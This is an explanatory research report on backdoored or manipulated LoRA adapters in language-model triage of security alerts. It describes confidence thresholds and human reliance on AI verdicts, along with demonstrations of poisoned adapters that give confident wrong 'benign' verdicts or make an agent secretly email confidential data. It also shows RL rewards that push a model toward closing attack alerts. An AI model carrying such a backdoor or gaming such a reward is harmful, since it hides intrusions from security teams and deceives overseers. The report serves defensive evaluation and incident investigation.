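In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale followed simulated attacks from the first log entry to the analysts' queue. The simulated company's infrastructure resembles public descriptions of Google's, and the company has 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. Detection rules produce signals, and a second stage combines signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. A language model then reads each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and writes a verdict and a stated confidence.

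Canale did not poison any of the models, so his results show the effects of ordinary errors. He counts an attack case as lost if the earlier stages detected it but triage left it with no open alert. In the first experiment, the earlier stages detected 39 of 73 attack cases. The model saw evidence of an attack in 59 alerts, or 46 for the agent in the last row.

| Triage | Attack alerts closed | Detected cases lost | False positives left per day |
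|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | None | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, stricter rule | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 agent with search tools | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 9.3 |

The basic rule requires a stated confidence of at least 0.7. With this rule, flash-lite, a small Google model, removed more than 90% of the false positives but lost 44% of the detected attacks. The stricter rule requires a stated confidence of at least 0.9 and also a risk score below 0.9 from the earlier stages. Because it changes two conditions, the table doesn't show how much the higher confidence requirement helped by itself.

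The stricter rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed (45%), but saved only 6 of the 17 lost cases (35%). Some of the 14 alerts probably belonged to the same attack as another of the 14, or to an attack that already had an open alert. Counting only alerts would therefore have overstated the benefit.

The sample is small. Even if the 39 cases were independent, 17 losses would be compatible with a true loss rate of roughly 30% to 60%. But any rate in that range is high for a model nobody has tampered with, and it limits how much harm a backdoor could add. With the basic rule, a manipulated model could have lost at most 22 more cases than flash-lite did. Canale also found that attackers who control some of an alert's text can sometimes get an untampered model to close the alert.

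### A confidence that never changes

For a version of the system that runs on a company's own machines, Canale used LoRA to train Qwen3 4B on 1,208 simulated alerts. Every training answer had a confidence of 0.9, and the resulting models gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. The stricter rule requires a confidence of at least 0.9 to close an alert, so this requirement excluded nothing. A threshold of 0.91 would have stopped the models from closing any alerts.

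The training data caused this by accident, but a malicious producer could do it on purpose. Canale suggests, but didn't test, calculating confidence separately instead of taking it from the model's text, for example by using the probability of the verdict, calibrated on alerts the model hasn't seen. This would remove the constant 0.9, but a strong backdoor could still give wrong verdicts a high probability.

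Canale then tested several models as the final stage of a more complete system in three simulated worlds. The earlier stages detected 127 of the 209 attack cases, but the model's verdict mattered for only 25 of them.

| Model | Cases lost out of 25 | False positives left per day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | None | 17.8 |
| LoRA-tuned Qwen3 4B, one pass over the data | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
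| LoRA-tuned Qwen3 4B, two passes over the data | 0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |

The LoRA-tuned models that lost fewer attacks also left more false positives, so much of the difference may come from how readily they close alerts rather than how well they recognise attacks. The two-pass model also trained on fewer types of attack, so it differed in more than the number of passes. Still, ordinary training choices changed the number of lost attacks from 0 to 15 out of 25 without any poisoning.

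The reinforcement learning shows how a training reward can encourage missed attacks. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and gained 0.5 for sending one to an analyst. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected score whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that perfectly maximized its expected score would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Lowering the threshold to 2% would require raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 48.5.

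Canale suggests that this incentive may explain another result. When he kept some attack types out of the training data, the one-pass model closed 36% of the alerts about those attacks. After reinforcement learning, it closed between 43% and 86% in six runs. He couldn't test the explanation directly because the constant 0.9 hid whatever probability the model assigned. Raising the penalty to 5 had mixed results, partly because this training method compares rewards within each small group of answers. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, a larger penalty for one of them makes no difference.

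### Fixed rules and overlapping alerts

The other 102 detected attacks in the complete system reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Some triggered rules that send alerts about rare and severe events straight to an analyst. Others had a risk score of 0.9 or more, and a fixed policy sends those alerts to an analyst without using the model.

The risk score comes from the detection rules. In the recommended version, a signal of strength s has weight w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is the number of times a day its rule fires. Each new signal then raises the risk r of the person, device or service it concerns:

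new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This example combines two signals of strength 0.8, starting from zero risk and ignoring the gradual decay of risk over time. If each signal comes from a rule that fires once a day, each has a weight of 0.73 and the combined risk is 0.93, so an analyst sees the alert. If the rules fire five times a day, each signal has a weight of 0.53 and the combined risk is 0.78, which is enough to raise an alert, but the model may close it.

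A manipulated adapter cannot affect this calculation, because it happens before the model receives any input. Even a model that answered "benign" with full confidence every time would have lost at most the 25 exposed cases, or 20% of the detected attacks. In the first experiment, such a model could have closed every alert under the basic rule and lost all 39 cases. The policy protects less well against an attacker who knows it, because they can choose kinds of attack that tend to stay below 0.9.

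Overlapping alerts kept many of the exposed cases from being missed. The complete system passes part of each signal's weight to connected entities, so suspicious activity on a laptop also raises the risk of its owner and of the services they use. As a result, one attack tends to produce several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. In the first experiment, which lacked these links, Gemini 4 closed only 21 such alerts but missed 12 cases.

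A trigger that appears in only one of several alerts would probably do little damage in this system, but one that appears in all of them might defeat the overlap. Canale's experiments don't test the second case.

Gemini 4's perfect result didn't hold on three new simulated worlds, where it lost four attacks. The bigger gap was in detection. In the original worlds, 82 of the 209 attacks never raised an alert that counted as a detection, so they would have been missed even without a manipulated adapter. The system detected only 14 of the 81 attacks whose types Canale had left out when he tuned the rules, compared with 113 of the 128 other attacks.

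The simulation is more favourable than a real company in several ways. Every system keeps logs, and complete tables link people to their devices and services. The two-day worlds also contain about 49 attacks a day against 200 employees, and more than half the alerts in the first experiment were about real attacks. A model in a real security team would mostly receive false alarms. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single kind of log, Canale's systems detected the hired attackers' activity only once within the false-alarm limit.

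Canale also designed the architecture he tested, and the LoRA-tuned models were trained on alerts from the same simulator, so the numbers of lost cases are a poor guide to what another company should expect. The value of a fixed policy depends less on these details, because a rule that ignores the model's output works the same way when the model is wrong.

### When an analyst sees the verdict

Sending less confident verdicts to analysts helps only if the analysts notice which verdicts are wrong. Bono (2025) tested this for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* with 167 professional analysts. Each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group of 52 worked without them.

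The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono created some. For the false negatives, he took malicious emails, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited the email. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed these emails 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group.

The verdict may not explain the entire difference. The agent sorted the emails for the first group, so the wrongly cleared email came after all those marked malicious and among many harmless ones. The control group saw the emails in random order. A third group saw the sorted emails without verdicts, but the published breakdown of errors compares only the first group and the control group.

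The analysts had good reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were correct about 95% of the time. A backdoored adapter could really be about that accurate on ordinary emails, and knowing this would make analysts less suspicious of its verdicts on emails that contain the trigger.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. So he supports resolving those emails automatically. This may be sensible when errors are rare accidents, but his argument is weaker when an attacker can choose which emails the agent gets wrong. Going by his figures, out of 100 malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, automatic resolution would miss all 100, analysts who see the agent's verdict would miss 46, and analysts who don't would miss 17.

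These figures change the arithmetic at the start of the section. The earlier estimate of 0.4 missed attacks assumed that analysts catch every error below the threshold. Suppose instead that they miss 46% of them:

5 × 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.46) × 0.4 = 1.1

If the analysts review the alerts without seeing the verdict and miss 17%, the estimate is 0.6. When 90% of the wrong verdicts reach the threshold, human error matters much less, and the estimate rises only from 1.7 to 1.8. Phishing emails may not be representative of other alerts, but if analysts see the model's answer first, a confidence threshold probably offers less protection than it appears to.

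Bono's trial didn't vary the agent's confidence from one email to the next, but an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared advice with high and low certainty. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct had a smaller effect. The differences are modest, and these ratings don't measure whether participants accepted wrong answers, but an analyst who feels sure is less likely to look for more evidence.

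*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few empirical studies have examined how trust signals affect security analysts' decisions to escalate alerts. Research in other settings suggests that reliance on wrong advice varies widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which used easy identification tasks, cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The cadets' training may have helped, although the two groups differ in other ways.

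In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In alert triage, an analyst can usually accept a "benign" verdict with a click, but disputing it means searching through several systems.

People might learn to discount a model that is regularly overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) investigates this by having participants predict, over many rounds, whether an AI's answer is correct, using only its reported confidence. Even people who are good at this would have trouble with a backdoor. If "99% confident" is reliable on every ordinary alert, the analyst learns to believe it, and the rare alert that triggers the backdoor looks the same. The analyst also can't learn from a wrong verdict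 until somebody discovers the attack.

Having analysts review more alerts can lower detection, because they sometimes dismiss real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks before human review, and analysts who recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When the analysts review about an eighth of the alerts, the final detection rate is 97.1% and the false-alarm rate is 12.6%. When they review all of them, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5%, which is about 90% of 98.4%. Analysts in this model can only reject alerts that the system has flagged. Reviewing alerts that a model has cleared can instead recover missed attacks, so the effect of human review depends on which alerts analysts see.

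A security team can have a model search for evidence and leave the decision to an analyst. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers built an AI companion that gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports for a working security operations centre. The analysts made the final decision, and the researchers told them to treat the output as support, not as an authoritative judgement. A manipulated adapter could still cause the model to leave incriminating evidence out of a draft, but the analyst would have more to check than a label and a confidence score.

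### False alarms and automatic responses

An altered adapter can also cause harm by labelling harmless alerts malicious, or by lowering confidence so that no alerts close automatically, which leaves analysts with more to read. Suppose they can handle 60 alerts a day and normally receive 50, one of which is a real attack. If the number rises to 250 and they choose which alerts to read at random, they have only a 24% chance of reading the real one that day, even if it is labelled correctly.

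Canale found a similar effect without a faulty model. With a limit of ten false positives a day, one version of the system found 62% of attacks on a simulated company, but only 32% after he multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten. The attacks were no harder to recognise, but the larger company produced more noise under the same limit.

Human review may remove only some of the extra alarms. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a false "malicious" verdict on a harmless email agreed with it 54% of the time. The control group classified the same emails as malicious 48% of the time, so analysts often mistook harmless emails for attacks anyway, and the false verdict made no clear difference.

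False alarms can do more damage when software acts on them. Google's *Triage and respond to cases* describes an example in which a confident "true positive" verdict automatically starts isolating a computer from the network. The action may be waiting for approval or already complete when an analyst opens the case. An attacker with a backdoor that produced confident "malicious" verdicts could use such a rule to disconnect a machine the company needs. Requiring approval would give someone a chance to stop the disconnection.

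Canale also simulated automatic responses, again with an unpoisoned model. The automatic system was faster on the attacks it contained but missed many that people would have caught. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes and made 76 reviews a day. When the system isolated machines or accounts on a "malicious" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and closed alerts the model called benign, it contained 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day.

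The system also took 16 actions a day, two of which hit harmless activity. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the daily totals to 14 actions and 1.3 mistakes, so most of the wrong actions came with very high stated confidence. In one example, the system isolated an engineer who was working on an incident, which would also delay the response.

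## Has a manipulated adapter caused a known breach?

A limited search found no breach that anyone has traced to a manipulated adapter's predictions. The search covered guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, and summaries of its incident reports. It also covered a few case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and disclosures by security companies and independent researchers. It did not cover newspaper archives, the AI Incident Database, advisories from NIST (the US standards institute) and national cyber agencies, or the individual entries in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index of more than 7,000 disclosed incidents. Any of these sources could record such a breach.

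The search did find harmful files labelled as LoRA weights, and demonstrations of adapters that make an AI agent leak data. The harm comes from code in the file in the first case and from the agent's actions in the second. Neither involves a wrong prediction that hides an attack, though reports often group both with poisoned classifiers.

### Files that run code when opened

Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository with two such files, both named as LoRA weights. When Ali opened them in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read system files and connected to outside servers. They also collected environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The repository already carried an "unsafe" flag when Ali reported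 it on 5 May 2026, but anyone could still download it.

Ali names no victim, and the repository was called "test-lora-weights", so it may have been a test. Ali considered this and still judged the behaviour malicious. The harm would happen when someone opened the file, before any weights reached a model, so the attack would work equally well with useless weights.

Two days later, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads and included a script that downloaded data-stealing malware onto Windows machines. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because the malware ran only if someone started the script. PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face*, which reproduces a MITRE ATLAS case study, describes models that gave an attacker remote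 control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them.

Automated scanning catches some of these files. A scanner at the financial technology company Ant Group monitored a copy of Hugging Face for more than three months and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. But a scanner that looks for harmful code can't find a backdoor in an adapter's weights. Many adapters use the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and their descriptions, so they contain no code to detect.

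### Adapters that make an agent leak data

Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, demonstrated an adapter that makes an office assistant secretly leak confidential data. Kaplan trained it on about 200 invented examples for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model. The assistant answered ordinary questions about drugs normally. When a message contained confidential drug data, it called an email tool to send the data to an outside address, then answered the question without mentioning the email. The email tool was fake, and no real data left the machine.

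Red Hat reproduced the demonstration in September 2026, also with invented data and a fake email tool. It used 270 training examples: 130 taught the model to leak data, and 140 taught normal behaviour, such as sending legitimate emails to colleagues. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. The model leaked nothing without the adapter. With it, the model leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential information, but not on the two ordinary prompts.

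Red Hat describes the backdoor as selective, but four prompts are too few to show how often it would fail or activate by accident. The result confirms that Kaplan's method works on another machine but provides little evidence about larger models. Both publishers also have a commercial interest, since Kaplan's company is building software to monitor agents and Red Hat sells the security products that its article recommends.

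Nearly half of Red Hat's training examples taught the leak, compared with 4.4% in Lelle's 25-example adapter. An attacker who produces the whole adapter doesn't need to keep that share low, because nobody else sees the training data.

Other companies have published similar demonstrations. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to plant a hidden coding behaviour in five open models. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a backdoor in a small model that runs an agent. The company merged the adapter into the base model, so a user would not have received a separate adapter file. Kaplan also cites *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 research paper in which downloadable adapters triggered malware and targeted phishing.

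These attacks are easier to notice afterwards than a wrong verdict. An email to an address that nobody typed can show up in the mail logs, but a wrongly closed alert looks like the many harmless ones that a triage system closes every day.

### Wrong verdicts that hide an attack

The best-documented example of a manipulated adapter classifying attacks as safe is still a laboratory experiment. Lelle's poisoned adapters misclassified injections from a test set, and no live system relied on their predictions.

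OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* mentions a case that looks closer to a real attack, in which an attacker replaces the model inside a mobile app with an altered one. OWASP links this to a "real attack on predictive AI" that affected 116 Google Play apps, including apps for recognising cash and authenticating faces. Changing a face-recognition model's predictions could let the wrong person in. But OWASP names no victim, and the case doesn't involve a LoRA adapter.

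OWASP also uses "actual attack" for researchers' demonstrations. One is PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to spread false information. According to PromptRiskDB, this was an exercise, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed it. The 116 apps may also come from research.

Vendors' descriptions can also make an exercise sound like a real incident. Trend Micro's ATLAS case study describes how an attacker could poison a company's model through its suppliers. Trend Micro calls the case "based on a real-world scenario", but PromptRiskDB lists it as an exercise.

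### What OWASP and MITRE say

OWASP's 2025 guidance treats LoRA adapters as a supply-chain risk and describes two attack scenarios. In one, a compromised supplier provides a bad adapter that someone merges into a model. In the other, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter during production. OWASP cites no incident for either, although it cites real or demonstrated attacks for several other scenarios on the same page.

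The infiltration scenario also doesn't clearly distinguish weights from code. OWASP imagines an adapter with "malicious code" that activates while the model runs and lets the attacker manipulate its outputs. Altered weights can change outputs without any code, and a company that checks only for code would miss the alteration. Neither scenario mentions a classifier that labels an attack as safe.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. SC Media reports that it lists adapters among the components that attackers could poison, tamper with or replace, but this is again a possibility, not a documented case. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the rest. Supply-chain risks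 fell from third place to fourth, and poisoning, which now includes tampering through fine-tuning, fell from fourth to fifth. The rankings don't show how many incidents, if any, involved an adapter.

The category closest to confident wrong verdicts is misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers false output credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Invicti quotes OWASP's explanation that when confident output drives a decision, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The incident data are evidence that confident errors cause trouble in practice, but the category includes ordinary mistakes, so the data don't show that anyone caused the errors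 on purpose.

MITRE ATLAS recommends signing models, cleaning training data and testing for triggers as defences against poisoned models in general. Trend Micro noted that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, and some of those are exercises.

OWASP also publishes quarterly summaries of attacks. These mix documented exploits with research (OWASP, 2025), and OWASP says its summary for early 2026 is not exhaustive. Claw Times lists several incidents from that summary, none of which involves a manipulated adapter. They include an agent that deleted users' emails and a leak of about 150 GB of tax and voter data. SC Media reports that attackers in that quarter exploited weak identity controls, excessive permissions and links between systems, and didn't focus only on flaws in the models.

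### Why a real case might stay hidden

A wrongly cleared attack leaves a closed alert that looks like thousands of others. The public would learn that a manipulated adapter was responsible only if the company discovered the intrusion some other way, traced it to the closed alert, established that the adapter had been altered, and published its findings.

Suppose the chances of these four steps are 50%, 50%, 10% and 20%. Only 0.5% of such breaches would then become public as adapter cases. If 20 had happened, the chance of seeing no public case would be

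0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%

If 1,000 breaches had happened, the chance that none would be known would be less than 1%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the breaches are independent, although one popular adapter with many victims would be easier to discover. Still, the calculation shows that the lack of known cases is reasonable evidence against a large wave of attacks but very weak evidence against a few.

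OWASP's 7,714 incidents do little to change this. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products, so they would rarely include an alert that was wrongly closed inside one company.

An attacker may also be able to remove the adapter afterwards. Red Hat points out that vLLM, a program for running language models, has a setting that lets anyone with access to its interface load and unload adapters while the server is running. The setting is off by default, and vLLM's code includes a warning that it is only for local development. Red Hat says an attack through it would leave no lasting trace beyond a routine log entry. That seems too strong, because in Red Hat's example the server loads the adapter from a file, which the attacker must first put somewhere the server can read.

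Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government supplies AI laboratories with backdoored adapters and found none. Kaplan compares the risk to a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Researchers showed in 2007 that the generator could contain a backdoor. Documents published in 2013 suggested that it did, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Kaplan acknowledges that parts of this story remain unconfirmed. The case shows how long a suspected backdoor can stay in use, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted one in an adapter.

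There may also be few cases to find, because the commercial triage agents don't appear to run adapters that customers download. An attacker who can persuade someone to download a file may gain more by putting malware in it. Even untampered classifiers miss many attacks, so an intruder may not need a backdoor.

OWASP argues that recorded prompt-injection attacks understate the risk because security teams work hard to stop them. That argument applies to adapters only if there is evidence that companies put similar effort into checking them. Otherwise, any low count could be taken as proof of a hidden danger.

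### Records that would establish the cause

To connect a breach to an adapter, investigators would need records from the moment the system closed the alert:

- the exact adapter and base model, including any classification head, with hashes and stored copies
- the full text the model received, after any software had shortened or rewritten it
- the verdict, the score for each label and the confidence the system used
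- the closing rule and threshold at that time, and a log entry showing that the rule closed the alert
- the times when anyone loaded, replaced or removed an adapter

The company has to keep these records for longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden. Storage space is unlikely to be a problem, since Red Hat's adapter took up only 35 MB and one copy is enough for every alert it handled.

Investigators could then replay the alert with the deployed adapter and a clean one. Take the invented alert about the account "svc-backup", which the model labelled benign with a score gap of 5.1, and suppose investigators suspect that the name of the intruder's script was a trigger. A replay might give these gaps, where a positive number favours "benign":

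| Adapter | Original alert | Same alert with the script renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed adapter | +5.1 | −3.0 |
| Clean adapter | −2.6 | −2.8 |

The script name changes the deployed adapter's gap by 8.1 but the clean adapter's by only 0.2. The clean adapter would have labelled the alert malicious, so the attack was missed because of how the deployed adapter responded to the name. If the clean adapter had instead given the original alert a gap of +4.5, its confidence in "benign" would have been 98.9%. The alert would then have closed at the 98% threshold anyway, and the manipulation would not explain the missed attack.

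A suitable clean adapter for comparison is hard to find. Ideally, it would be trained on the same data without the poison, but a company that downloaded the adapter usually doesn't have that data. The base model is a poor substitute because ordinary fine-tuning can change verdicts too, as it did for Alice's alerts in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment. Investigators who compared the poisoned Qwen model only with the untuned one would have blamed the poison for errors that clean training also produced. An adapter that the company trained on its own checked alerts would be a better comparison, though still imperfect.

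Even a convincing replay wouldn't prove intent. An adapter can accidentally learn to treat a script name as harmless if the name appeared only in benign training alerts. Red Hat recommends recording who trained each adapter, on which base model and with what data, and signing the result. With those records, investigators could look for mislabelled examples containing the script name and find out who added them.

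## How should the damage be measured?

The damage from a manipulated adapter is the extra harm it causes compared with a clean adapter trained for the same job. A tester can measure it at three levels: how many more attacks the adapter labels benign, how many more of those verdicts reach the threshold for closing an alert, and how many more attacks end up with no open alert. The damage from one adapter can differ greatly between levels.

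### Comparing the adapter with a clean twin

The tester trains two adapters on the same base model, with the same ordinary examples, settings and random seed, and adds poison to one of them. Both then label the same malicious inputs, once unchanged and once with the trigger. Lelle's experiment with 25 poisoned examples provides all four error rates:

| Injections missed | Without trigger | With trigger |
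|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Poisoned adapter | 8.3% | 100% |

The label-level damage is 98.3 percentage points, the difference in the right-hand column. Subtracting the clean adapter's rate removes errors that the trigger text would cause anyway. The left-hand column shows whether poisoning made the adapter worse in general, which it didn't here.

A tester without a clean adapter might compare the poisoned adapter with and without the trigger, which gives a difference of 91.7 points. That figure combines the backdoor's effect with any effect the trigger text has on models in general. Here the text made the clean adapter slightly better at catching injections, so the comparison understates the damage. With other triggers, it can badly overstate the damage.

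Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how badly. They ran clean and poisoned classifiers on the same triggered texts and called the gap the attack success rate difference. These are some of their results for BERT:

| Trigger | Task | Clean model fooled | Poisoned model fooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
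| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |

The 90% success rate on hate speech overstates the backdoor's strength, because the rate was almost as high without any poisoning. Shen and colleagues found two causes. Rewriting a text as poetry can make it unlike anything in the training data, and it can also change the meaning so that the "wrong" label becomes the right one.

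The second cause matters for security tests. Adding a phrase before an alert doesn't change what the intruder did, but a rewritten command may no longer run, and a model that calls it harmless would then be correct. Testers therefore have to check that each triggered input is still an attack. They should also keep the sign of the difference. Shen and colleagues use its absolute value, which would count a trigger as damaging even if it made the poisoned model more accurate.

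Lelle added the poisoned examples to the ordinary ones instead of replacing any, so both adapters trained on the same correctly labelled injections. Replacing some would have left the poisoned adapter with fewer of these to learn from, which might have caused some of its misses. A stricter test would include a third adapter, trained on the same triggered injections with their correct labels. If it also missed triggered attacks, the cause would be the phrase or the extra examples, not the false labels.

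The tester should also try an unrelated phrase of similar length. If it causes as many misses as the suspected trigger, the adapter may be reacting to any added text or labeling everything benign. When the trigger is a user name, the tester can swap in a different user name and keep the rest of the alert the same. Karlsen and Eilertsen's alert study lacks this comparison, so its 100% miss rate is hard to interpret.

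### Several training runs and unfamiliar attacks

The two adapters in a single pair can differ by chance, so the tester should train several pairs with different seeds. The number of adapters limits the precision as much as the number of test inputs does. With 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's three adapters averaged 68.9% attack success with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. A rough 95% interval for the average runs from about 15% to 100%, even though the adapters labelled 180 triggered prompts in total. Testing more prompts would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation comes from training. With twenty adapters and the same spread, the interval would be about 10 points either way.

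The results for each adapter should be available as well as the average, since a malicious producer can publish the best of several.

Using the same seed for both members of a pair removes only some of the random variation between them, because extra examples can change the order in which the training program draws the ordinary ones. The simulator in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* avoids a similar problem by using a separate stream of random numbers for additions, so an altered world contains exactly the original events plus the new ones. A training program could keep the ordinary examples in a fixed order the same way.

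Choosing which adapters to count can also distort a result. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) set their selection criteria before looking at confidence figures. They tested published adapters trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when a message contained a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. For each combination of model and trigger, they ran 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 matched prompts without it. A combination qualified if the model's accuracy was at least 90% without the trigger and at most 60% with it, and if enough of its confidence reports were readable.

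Six of the twelve combinations qualified. Setting the criteria in advance prevents researchers from picking the combinations with the most striking confidence. But the results then cover only backdoors that work, so an estimate of the average damage across all twelve would also have to include the six that didn't qualify.

Attack types absent from training need a separate test. A random split can put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. To avoid this, the tester removes whole attack types from both adapters' training data, including the poisoned examples. The clean adapter will probably miss more of these attacks, which changes how much of the damage is due to the backdoor. Suppose the clean adapter misses 5% of familiar attacks and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while the poisoned adapter misses 95% of both when the trigger is present. The backdoor then raises the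 miss rate by 90 percentage points on familiar attacks and 55 on unfamiliar ones. If the trigger had no effect on unfamiliar attacks, the adapter would have learned a narrower rule that ties the trigger phrase to particular kinds of attack.

### Errors above the closing threshold

The high-confidence error rate is the share of truly malicious inputs that the model labels benign with confidence at or above the closing threshold τ:

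H(τ) = (malicious inputs labelled benign with confidence ≥ τ) / (all malicious inputs tested)

In an invented test, a clean and a suspect adapter each label 60 malicious inputs that contain the trigger, and the threshold is 0.9.

| | Clean adapter | Suspect adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign | 3 (5%) | 57 (95%) |
| Labelled benign with confidence of at least 0.9 | 1 (1.7%) | 54 (90%) |

The manipulation raises the high-confidence error rate from 1.7% to 90%, an increase of 88.3 percentage points. Since both adapters were tested on the same inputs, at least 53 of the 60 attacks were at risk of automatic closing only with the suspect adapter. If 12 of that adapter's errors had reached the threshold instead of 54, the rate would have been 20%, and most of the wrong verdicts would have gone to an analyst.

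Confident errors have to be counted as a share of all malicious inputs. Dividing by the number of errors instead gives 33% for the clean adapter and 95% for the suspect one, which measures how confident the errors are but not how common they are. An adapter that missed only one attack in 60 would still score 100% if it made that one error with 95% confidence.

Confidence, like labels, has to be compared with the clean adapter's, because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also make wrong answers confident. A manipulation can also change only the confidence, as Obadinma and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers did. If the suspect adapter made the same three errors as the clean one but made all of them with at least 0.9 confidence, comparing labels would show no damage, even though the high-confidence error rate would triple from 1.7% to 5%.

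The result depends on the threshold. Of the 54 verdicts above 0.9, anywhere from none to all 54 might also exceed 0.98. A tester who saves both label scores for every input can calculate the rate at any threshold later. It also helps to compare the share of harmless alerts that each adapter closes at the same threshold, because an adapter that closes more alerts of every kind may not be backdoored. A backdoor should raise the closure rate for triggered attacks and leave the rate for ordinary alerts roughly unchanged.

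The tester also has to use the same confidence figure as the real system. If the model writes an explanation before its verdict, averaging the probabilities of all the tokens can hide an uncertain verdict. In a 100-token answer where the verdict is one token with a probability of 0.55 and every other token has 0.95, the average is 0.946. Asad and colleagues used this kind of average, which suits their study of long answers but would be wrong for a closing rule.

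A model's stated confidence can depend on how the question is worded. Asad and colleagues asked separately how likely an answer was to be correct and how firmly the model could defend it. When models gave deceptive answers, they often gave a higher rating for defending the answer than for its being correct. A vague request for "confidence" could elicit either rating. The scale also matters. Asad and colleagues used ten categories and converted each to the midpoint of its range, so the highest possible value was 0.95. A system that used this scale but required 98% confidence to close an alert would never close one.

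Their results also bear on whether backdoored models are confidently wrong. When a prompt told an ordinary model to give a false answer, low reported belief in that answer was a good sign of deception. It was a weaker sign for the backdoored models, because some of them reported high belief in their triggered false answers. The questions weren't about security and the models reported their own confidence, but this is closer to a direct test than anything in the alert studies.

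### Why an average can hide the damage

A deployer might hope to see the damage in the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the set has 10,000 predictions. Twenty are triggered attacks that the model labelled benign with confidence 0.99, and the other 9,980 are perfectly calibrated. The increase in ECE is

20 × 0.99 / 10,000 = 0.00198

or about 0.002. The high-confidence error rate on the triggered attacks is 100%.

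Confident errors from a backdoor can even lower the ECE, making the model look better calibrated. Suppose that 4,980 ordinary predictions in the highest confidence bin have an average confidence of 98.5% and are right 99% of the time, so the model is slightly underconfident there. Adding the 20 errors lowers the bin's accuracy to 98.6%, almost equal to its average confidence. The bin's contribution to the ECE then falls from about 0.0025 to 0.0005.

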